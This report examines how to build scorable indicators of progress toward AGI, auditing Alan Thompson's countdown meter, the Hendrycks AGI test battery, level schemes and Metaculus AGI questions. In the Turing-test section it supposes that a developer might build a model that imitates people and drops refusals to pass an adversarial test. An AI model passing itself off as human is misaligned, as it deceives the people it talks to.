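# Designing Progress Indicators for General AI That Can Be Scored

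## What a progress indicator is and what scoring it requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, though writers differ on which people, which tasks and whether robotics counts. A progress indicator is any stated measure or event that someone uses to say how far AI has come. Public examples include percentage meters, test scores and dated forecasts. Scoring an indicator means comparing what people predicted with what happened, which works only if people who disagree about AI can agree on what happened.

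On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Five days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang had already declared this once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

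In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a researchers' body with its own conference and journal, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, the Wozniak coffee test (a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen) and the Nilsson employment test (a machine must be able to do ordinary paid jobs). None of these tests is generally accepted, and nobody had tried Astra directly on several of the abilities they cover.

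Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, according to a report quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the company's earlier agreement with Microsoft. While the AGI clause in that agreement stood, the two companies had a reason to settle who would decide whether AGI had been reached and on what evidence. Without the clause, OpenAI loses little by leaving the term vague, and Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it "not useful" a year before, as Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*.

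### Competing definitions

At least four standards are in use, and each has its own difficulty for anyone who wants to decide whether AI has met it.

| Standard | Where it appears | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the median human | Informal industry usage | Unclear whether this means the median on each task or one ordinary person's whole range |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, with or without manual work |
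| Outperforms humans at every task | Surveys of AI researchers, under the name "high-level machine intelligence" | The single worst task sets the date |
| Full automation of labour | The same surveys | Readers easily mistake what machines could do for what employers have adopted |

OpenAI's definition of AGI appears in two wordings. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes the company's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, says the company defines it as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A model could meet the second, looser definition by beating most people in examinations and still be unable to do most jobs.

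Part of the trouble is that the word combines two quantities. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can attempt, and level is how well it does them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived with the first large language models, as Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet to learn. So AGI arrived three years before Astra, may have arrived with Astra, or has not arrived yet, depending on who is judging, and nobody in this dispute has a fact about the models wrong.

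The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when AI would reach certain levels of capability. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116.

Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both dates, and defined full automation as the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job, so the date for full automation should be no later than the date for tasks. Much of the 69-year gap therefore looks like a reaction to the words "task" and "occupation". *Artificial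 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, instead explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economies to have adopted the machines, but the survey's definition requires only that the machines could be built.

The same problem affects claims about how fast expectations are moving. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Both figures are accurate, so the size of the reported change depends on which definition is used. Sarma and colleagues add that a change of framing can shift the answer by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is about as large as the 13-year change between surveys.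 But they do not attribute all disagreement to wording, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Four kinds of indicator

Four instruments offer something firmer than a declaration. One is a capability meter, a single number or level that its author sets by judgement. Brockman's "I think we're there" is in effect a meter with two levels, reached and not reached. A finer meter might be a web page that puts AI 90% of the way to AGI and moves to 92% after an impressive release.

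A milestone list bases the judgement on separate achievements. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this list in reply to Huang.

A measured quantity is the result of a procedure that others can repeat. One example is a score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) in which an AI agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words.

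A forecasting question has a deadline or date range, resolution criteria (the written conditions for deciding the answer) and a resolver (the person, panel, platform or data source that applies them). The forecasting platform Metaculus runs well-known questions of this form on the date of AGI. Most forecasting questions are built on an existing milestone or measured quantity, so a weakness in that milestone or quantity also weakens the question.

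### The clairvoyant test

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the Astra launch, Brockman recalled reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper as a young programmer. He admired Turing's approach to defining intelligence. Brockman said Turing did not know what it meant for a machine to be intelligent, so he proposed an operational test of whether a person could tell the machine from a human in conversation.

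Decision analysts check whether such a replacement has worked by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including every test result, every payroll and every model inside every laboratory, but offers no opinions. The question is clear if the clairvoyant could answer it immediately, and needs more work if the clairvoyant would have to ask what it means. This test separates doubt about the world from doubt about words. When a forecaster gives 40% to a vague question, readers can't tell whether the forecaster thinks the event has a 40% chance of happening, or is sure it will happen and sees a 40% chance that the judge will call it by that name.

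The clairvoyant could not score "AGI by 2030" without knowing whether "by 2030" includes the year 2030, which of the four standards applies, whether an unreleased model counts, and whether a company may pool several systems. The last point came up within days of the Astra launch, when OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The AGI Society cautioned against crediting Astra with abilities that several systems had shown between them.

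These gaps directly affect the score. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 gave an 80% chance to "AGI by the end of 2026". A common formula squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The forecaster gets an excellent score of 0.04 if Brockman is the judge, but 0.64 if Bach is, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%.

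The question "Will ARC Prize's results page show GPT-6 Astra at 90% or higher on ARC-AGI-3 on 31 December 2026?" names a source, a threshold and a date, but the clairvoyant would still have to ask which test setup counts. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around a model during a test) used by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Adding "using the standard harness" to the question would let the clairvoyant answer it.

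A question can include a number and still be unclear. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems having substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether the 50% is measured in hours, papers or spending, and how much automation counts as substantial.

### Three tests for an indicator

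A question can be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer and still be a poor indicator. The following chapters apply three tests: whether an indicator resolves without dispute, whether it tracks capabilities that matter for risk, and whether it resists goalpost shifting, which means making the criteria for success stricter or looser after seeing results.

People can still dispute how a clearly worded question resolves, because a real resolver, unlike the clairvoyant, cannot see inside every company. The question "Has any laboratory trained a model that can do a week of its engineers' work unaided?" might be clear enough once someone has defined the work, but an outsider would have to take the laboratory's word for the answer.

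An indicator can also be easy to score without being useful. An ARC-AGI-3 score is easy to look up once the harness is specified, but ARC Prize itself warns against treating saturation of the benchmark (scores so near the maximum that it no longer separates the best systems) as proof of AGI. Independent researchers also warned that Astra's record benchmark scores owed much to heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The automation of AI research, by contrast, is a useful indicator that is hard to score. Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, which makes it closely relevant to risk, but the companies that could measure it have competitive reasons to withhold the figures.

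People can change their interpretation of a result even when nobody disputes the result itself. Everyone accepted that computers had beaten the world's best players at chess and later at Go. But after each advance, Musser writes, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to erase the distinction. A designer can guard against such reinterpretation only by writing down beforehand what a given outcome would show.

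### Whether AGI is a threshold at all

A more basic objection is that AI has no single threshold to cross, because its abilities are so uneven. OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which the AGI Society collected, give this some support. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a system with this profile would meet some definitions of AGI years before others, and the "arrival date" would mostly depend on which weaknesses the chosen definition allows.

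The objection is strong against meters and against any question that uses "AGI" without defining it, but much weaker against indicators of particular abilities. Sarma and colleagues, who define AGI by most economically valuable work and accept that other definitions give other dates, argue that the questions behind the term still matter for decisions. Defence planners prepare for scenarios that are plausible and would have serious consequences, without first agreeing on the probability of war. Governments can likewise use AI forecasts to ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will come. For that purpose, Sarma and colleagues prefer several imperfect signals to one definitive metric. They also want forecasts of what would happen under different choices, since an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy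 would change that chance.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI judged that the model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest cyber capabilities. OpenAI based these decisions on its judgement of one ability and did not need to settle whether Astra was AGI.

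## Auditing an informal meter or milestone list

OpenAI could decide how to release Astra because it judged one ability separately. A capability meter combines every ability into a single number, so a reader who wants to know how informative that number is has to work backwards from whatever its author has published. An audit of either a meter or a milestone list can follow five steps.

1. Find the endpoint. Write down in one sentence what 100%, the top level or the last item means, and check that the author uses that meaning throughout.
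2. Find the unit. Ask what one point or one item stands for, and whether a point near the bottom is worth the same as a point near the top.
3. Find the rule for moving the number. A rule exists if a stranger who read the same news would have moved the number by the same amount.
4. List the gates, meaning the conditions that the author attached in advance to particular readings, and look up what the author cited when the number passed each one.
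5. Look for an outcome that would count against the indicator, by lowering the number or by showing that an earlier rise was a mistake.

Copies of the page saved at different dates make the audit more reliable, because authors can edit old entries.

### Thompson's countdown to AGI

Alan D. Thompson, an Australian consultant who writes a newsletter on AI, publishes a percentage and a log of the events behind it in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (2020–2026). The percentage reached 99% in September 2026 and was still 99% on 11 November.

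| Date | Reading | What Thompson cited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | 61% | Google's Gemini Ultra passing 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
| September 2024 | 81% | OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering |
| April 2025 | 94% | The humanoid robot NEO working on its own in a home |
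| July 2026 | 98% | Google's Gemini Robotics 2 controlling a humanoid's whole body |
| September 2026 | 99% | Figure's Helix 2.5 doing chores in 30 unfamiliar homes |

The endpoint is unclear because Thompson gives several. One defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of the median human. Another requires it to understand the world as well as any human in practically every field and to be able to act physically. A machine that matched the median person would meet the first definition but not the second, because specialists would beat it in their own fields. Thompson also describes the median human through a short list of milestones, which include speaking two languages, scoring about 1050 on the SAT, being able to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and being able to assemble IKEA furniture.

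The meter has no stated unit. It rose eight points for Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm, and four for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The first ten points cover work from the earliest theory of neural networks to beyond the perceptron, so a point can't stand for a fixed amount of time, effort or ability.

Thompson gives a reason for most entries but no rule that others could apply. When language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, he left the number at 94%. That fits the definition, since the median human could not win a medal. But in late 2024 he had added five points for o1 and four for its successor, o3, largely because of their scores on examinations that the median human would fail.

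### What happened at the gates

Thompson attached conditions to three readings. At around 50%, AI would be helpful, honest and harmless, with a focus on truthfulness. At around 60%, a language model would control an autonomous body that could move and handle objects. At around 80%, a machine would pass the Wozniak coffee test, finding the tools for itself.

The number reached 50% in June 2023 with a Harvard technique that adjusts a model's internal activations to make its answers more truthful. The technique was research towards truthfulness, which the page's ability table marks as unmet for every year before 2026. Thompson declared truthfulness met in October 2026, when the meter already stood at 99%, because Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a false answer to only 15% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 51%. Thompson's human benchmark was how often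 people lie, which is different from how often they make honest mistakes.

In March 2023, Thompson wrote that the countdown required physical embodiment to reach 60%. That December, Thompson raised it from 56% to 61% based on Gemini Ultra's exam score and its ability to handle images, audio and video. Some embodied systems did exist, and Thompson had logged a robot dog connected to ChatGPT in October and logged Tesla's Optimus robot at 61% in December, but neither was the basis for moving the countdown past 60%.

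The mismatch is plainer at 80%. The number rose from 76% to 81% in September 2024 because o1 answered all of Thompson's own test prompts correctly. That month Thompson also noted that NEO had walked into a strange house and made filter coffee, but questioned whether it had found the tools itself. Thompson recorded this as information that did not move the meter. The ability table lists no machine as able to make coffee in a strange kitchen in 2024 or 2025. In September 2026, Thompson declared the coffee test fulfilled "at scale", citing Helix 2.5, which had been shown tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, but never making coffee.

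The last point now depends on a fourth condition. In September 2026, Thompson said this condition required robots to carry out multi-step assembly as reliably as an average human. A month later, it depended on "a single demonstration". The ability table marks assembling IKEA furniture as achieved by AI in 2026, but a log entry from November lists the same milestone as still open. The table also marks sensing temperature and texture as achieved from 2025, but the November log lists both as unsolved. A forecasting question that named this page as its source could therefore resolve either way on the same day.

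### Why the number slowed down

From November 2020 to April 2025, Thompson's countdown rose 64 points in 53 months, or about 1.2 points a month. It then took 17 months to rise another five, which is under 0.3 a month. Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines benchmark results, shows no similar slowdown. Its leading score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at roughly 1.2 points a month both before and after December 2025. Over the same ten months, the countdown went from 94% to 97%. The two scales have different units, so their changes in pace can be compared but not the sizes of their increases.

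One explanation is that Thompson took smaller steps to delay reaching 100%. At the old pace, the remaining six points would have lasted about five months, and Thompson would have had to declare AGI around September 2025. The log lists six robotics advances at 97% between January and June 2026, and at most the first of them moved the meter.

The other explanation is that fewer things counted. When OpenAI released Astra to partners, Thompson left the number unchanged and wrote that further increases depended on progress in adaptive learning, physical dexterity and the senses. If those are the abilities AI still lacks, it is sensible for the countdown to track them and not improvements in mathematics. But improvements in mathematics had moved it before, so the early and late points measure different things. Without a unit, nobody can tell whether the last points were harder to achieve or each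 represented less progress.

The countdown is also hard to disprove. No entry in the log lowers the number, even where Thompson later judged that a gate had not yet been met. In February 2025, Thompson wrote that the countdown would hit 100% as soon as multimodal models and humanoid bodies came together. The next month, Google presented Gemini Robotics and its partnership with the humanoid maker Apptronik, and the meter moved from 91% to 92%.

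### Extrapolating from the meter

Readers took the percentages seriously enough to project them forward, and Thompson published four of the results.

| Made in | Author and method | Date given for 100% | Reading that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Dennis Xiloj, using GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | BeginningInfluence55, polynomial regression | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | SecretMan, from a chart | July 2026 | 98% |
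| December 2023 | Dennis Xiloj, using GPT-4 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

All four dates passed without the meter reaching 100%. Thompson decided how much a point was worth, so missing by one or two points doesn't mean a forecast was nearly right. The readers were in effect predicting what Thompson would write next. His scoring also affected Xiloj's two forecasts. Between June and December 2023, the meter jumped from about 50% to 64%, and the projected date for AGI moved almost six months earlier.

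### A published test battery

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also produces a percentage, but builds it from listed abilities. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains worth ten points each, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results by studying which abilities vary together.

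| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
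| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The first version of the paper scored GPT-5 at 58%, the figure Thompson quotes. Thompson's own countdown put GPT-4 at 48% and o3, which Thompson treats as comparable to GPT-5, at 88%.

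Each domain's ten points are split between narrower abilities, so a reader can see where a system lost points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind (working out what others know or believe) and planning. It scored two of the four points for induction and none for adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback. In memory retrieval, it scored four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding hallucination.

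This gives the score a clearer endpoint and unit than Thompson's meter has, though the rule for moving it still leaves room for judgement. The battery specifies tasks rather than supplying a fixed dataset that a computer could mark, partly because companies can train on a fixed test and a model can pass one without having the ability it is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time, and they accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. A forecaster therefore needs to know who the grader will be.

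### The dispute over the battery

Thompson rejected the definition in October 2025, mainly on the grounds that AGI had always meant the median human and that a "highly proficient" educated adult was an expert's standard, introduced just as AI was about to reach the old one. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a perfect score means mastery of every tested area, which is more than having a degree. But they were publicly setting out their own target, and it is hard to call that moving the goalposts when Thompson's page contains a definition that mentions "any human". Thompson and the paper's 33 authors disagree about which people to compare machines with.

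They also differ on whether to test physical abilities. The battery leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Thompson replies that a system unable to act in the physical world is not general, and notes that intelligence tests for children include handling blocks and other objects. Either position is workable if the author states it. But the choice greatly affects the date, because Thompson's last point depends on a robot, while the battery's biggest gap is a model's inability to retain what it learns.

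Thompson also calls the underlying theory controversial, noting that one of the paper's co-authors, Kevin McGrew, has dismissed *g*, the general factor in intelligence, as a statistical artefact. The authors answer that nearly all major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, and they direct readers to its critics. The dispute over *g* hardly affects the score, because adding up ten abilities doesn't require a general factor behind them. A bigger worry is that the theory describes how abilities correlate in people. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for memory storage, which suggests that abilities correlate differently in machines.

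Thompson's charge of bias is weak. Thompson aims it at an unnamed "long-time AI critic" from New York University, evidently Gary Marcus, but another co-author, Adam Khoja, thinks ordinary engineering will close most of the gaps. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models.

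The equal weights have drawn a different kind of criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the battery an improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system could earn nine points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another.

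A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be much stricter, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-5 would score 0% because of its memory, and GPT-4, which has four zeros, would also score 0%, so the indicator would show no progress between two very different models. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system at 90% could still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. This is a better remedy than the geometric mean because readers can then apply whatever weights suit their purpose.

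The battery's main shortcoming in practice is that Hendrycks and colleagues have hardly used it. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, their website still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Thompson's meter, despite its faults, had moved four points in that time.

The lack of updates also affects the one dated forecast attached to the battery. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The high threshold avoids much of the averaging problem, since a model that loses at most five points overall must score at least five in every domain. But Khoja did not name a grader. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja expressed more confidence in the forecast but restated the threshold as 95 or more, so a score of exactly 95 would now count.

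### Level schemes and clocks

Some authors sort systems into levels instead of using percentages. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" separates the breadth of a system's abilities from how well it performs, as the AGI Society notes. A general system is "competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "expert" if it matches the 90th. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the comparison with skilled people, arguing that employers do not fill jobs with randomly chosen humans. Because DeepMind compares systems with skilled adults, its "50th percentile" is a far more demanding standard than Thompson's.

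Percentiles give the levels a real unit, but the list of tasks is still open. DeepMind's researchers describe it only as a wide range of non-physical tasks, including ones that involve thinking about one's own thinking. The levels are also so broad that the label can stay the same through several generations of models. The 2025 update of the scheme rated the best systems "emerging", the level below "competent".

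In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a list of five levels of AI: chatbots, problem-solvers, agents, systems that aid invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) complained that AGI appears nowhere on the list, so nobody could say whether it would arrive at level four, level five or later. The order of the levels is also doubtful. OpenAI told staff that it was only approaching level two, yet DeepMind had reported seven months earlier that its FunSearch system had used a language model to make new mathematical discoveries, which looks more like level four. The levels describe kinds of product, and AI companies need not build them in that order.

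Clock-style meters copy the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows the danger of global catastrophe as time left until midnight. The business school IMD started an AI Safety Clock in 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight, where midnight stands for uncontrolled AGI. The minutes don't measure time, and a reader can't convert them into a probability. One advantage of a clock over a countdown like Thompson's is that readers expect its hands to move backwards when the danger recedes.

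### What meters do well

One person can run a meter for years, and anybody can read it at a glance. Its most useful part is usually the log. In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson dated the entries, linked most of them to their sources, and left the old gates and failed extrapolations on the page. He made a few edits between the March 2025 and November 2026 versions, adding an entry on a smell sensor under December 2024 and removing one about a rumoured OpenAI project from November 2023. The percentages from late 2023 onwards are the same in both versions.

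The notes beside the readings often contain better indicators than the readings themselves. When Thompson moved the meter to 98% in July 2026, the entry included a test result in which a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Thompson judged this to be below median human reliability. Another laboratory could repeat that test, and a forecaster could predict next year's figure.

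## Questions that bundle several tests into one AGI date

Few people would accept a single test as proof of AGI, so some forecasting questions combine several tests and ask when one system will pass them all. The two best-known examples are on Metaculus, which publishes the median of its users' forecasts. A user posted the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), in January 2020. A harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Metaculus, 2020), followed that August.

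The weak question was still open in late October 2026, after at least two of its predicted dates had passed, and its Metaculus median was then 3 September 2027. The strong question was still open in early December, when its Metaculus median was 15 April 2030.

### The four tests in the weak question

The question's full text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires "a single unified software system" to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily.

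| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set, such as WinoGrande, on which people also reach 90% |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of human students, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play |

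The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it could pass. If people disagree, the question's author votes along with two AI experts he chooses. The resolution date is the day someone first described the system publicly, even if the vote comes much later.

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that he considered the Turing test passed by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. This is a reasonable summary of what AI could do, but the evidence for each of the three doesn't meet the requirements as the question words them.

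### The Turing test

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges exchanged text messages with hidden people and programs and tried to tell them apart. No program ever won the silver medal. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, the organisers last held the contest in 2019, in a very different format without judges. The weak question opened a few months later, so it took its standard from a contest that had already ended.

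The criterion is still usable because the words "of the type" allow a similar test to count. A separate Metaculus question from 2021, which lacked this wording, asked when the contest itself would award the silver medal. Metaculus resolved that question as ambiguous in March 2025.

The best-known candidate for a similar test is a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a model, and then decided which was the human. Judges judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona.

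Judges chose the model as the human 73% of the time. That is a pass by the usual standard, since a judge who can't tell the two apart should choose the model about half the time. But 73% also means that the judges detected a difference and misread it, because reversing every verdict would have made them right in 73% of cases. People who knew how such models write might have read the difference correctly.

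Metaculus's administrators have said that they interpret the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, based on old transcripts in which judges asked the chatbots Winograd questions. A five-minute test with ordinary participants is much easier. An informed judge could propose a board game, which GPT-4 played poorly, or ask for something that AI companies train their models to refuse. Most commercial models would reveal that they are AIs by politely declining, however intelligent they were. To get a model through the test, a developer would probably have to build a version that imitates people and drops some of those refusals.

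*On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can keep looking for a system's weaknesses instead of giving every system the same exam.

### Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only with some knowledge of the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original set of schemas but only 77.7% on WinoGrande, the harder set named in the question. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. Google's PaLM 2 passed the threshold in 2023 with 90.9%, so AI has met this criterion, but not with the model Mollick credited.

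GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in OpenAI's tests, compared with the question's 75th-percentile figure of 600 for 2016. OpenAI supplied images only for problems that needed them, whereas the question requires the system to work from images of the pages alone. Current models read images so well that this difference in format hardly matters.

The restriction on training data is a bigger problem. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could answer every question correctly and still fail. The author presumably wanted to exclude memorised answers. The clairvoyant could check this condition, but AI companies do not publish full lists of their training material, so the three voters could not check it unless a company opened its records to them.

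### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding traps. The game became a standard problem in AI research because an agent that learns by trial and error can play for a long time without scoring a point, which leaves it nothing to learn from. The question makes the game harder still by allowing only 100 hours of play, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. Researchers commonly trained Atari agents on 200 million frames, or about 926 hours.

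Forecasters overestimated progress on this game. In 2021, Metaculus asked for the best score that a machine-learning model with no built-in knowledge of the game would have reached by 14 February 2023. The median forecast was 1.08 million points. The actual best was 43,791, about 1/25 of that and at the bottom of the range that the question offered. The record had apparently not changed in two years, even though language models improved enormously in that time. Researchers may have lost interest in the game.

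Writing about GPT-4, Matuschak judged that a specially tuned version could immediately pass three of the four tests, but that it ran too slowly to play the fourth, Montezuma's Revenge, in real time. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, calls the weak question "resolved in spirit" and says this one game is keeping it open.

In September 2026, a video showed GPT-6 Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge, though the video's author doubted that the run met the question's detailed requirements. The question requires the system to see only the screen, so a harness that passes it the player's coordinates would disqualify the attempt. The system must visit all 24 rooms, so finishing a level by a shorter route isn't enough. It must also "learn" the game within 100 hours of play, and nobody has settled whether a model that read walkthroughs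 during training has done so or already knew the game.

The time limit is also unclear. Notebookcheck reported that when a player known as CozyBlaze had Astra play the puzzle game Portal, the game froze whenever the model needed to think. The run produced about 24 hours of raw footage, which CozyBlaze cut to two. If an Atari run works the same way, the 100 hours could include the pauses or only the time when the game is moving. The words "the equivalent of" favour counting only game time, which would make the limit easy to meet, but a voter could reasonably object that it isn't "real-time play" if the game pauses while the model thinks.

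### The requirement for a single system

Mollick's count relied on three different models, but the question requires a single "unified" system. Its author said such a system should be able to describe its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during a game. He said he wanted to exclude a set of specialised programs "cobbled together" for the occasion, not to test introspection.

This distinction was clear in 2020, because the programs that played Atari games could not read and the language models could not see. It is less clear for an AI agent that uses tools. If Astra wrote a small program to control the game and then watched it play, some judges would call that one system solving a problem, and others would call it two systems.

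The rules accept a statement from the developers, so a company could settle much of this by making one. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" does not qualify, because he named no tests. A qualifying statement would have to cover all four tests, including the number of SAT exams in the training data, and OpenAI has little to gain from making it.

### The tests in the strong question

The strong question replaces all four tests with harder ones that "at least some humans" can pass. It also requires a unified system that can answer questions about its reasoning and report on its progress while it builds a model.

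| Test | Requirement | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Two hours, adversarial, with text, images and audio | No published test of this length and kind |
| General knowledge | On MMLU, a mean of 90% and at least 75% in each of 57 subjects | Gemini Ultra's mean passed 90% in December 2023 |
| Programming | 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, on the first attempt | Companies now mostly report newer coding tests |
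| Robotics | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | Robots have done household chores, but their fine assembly is unreliable |

*When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, allows participants in the Turing test to send images and audio files as well as text, as in an ordinary messaging application. That excludes the GPT-4.5 study, which used five-minute, text-only tests.

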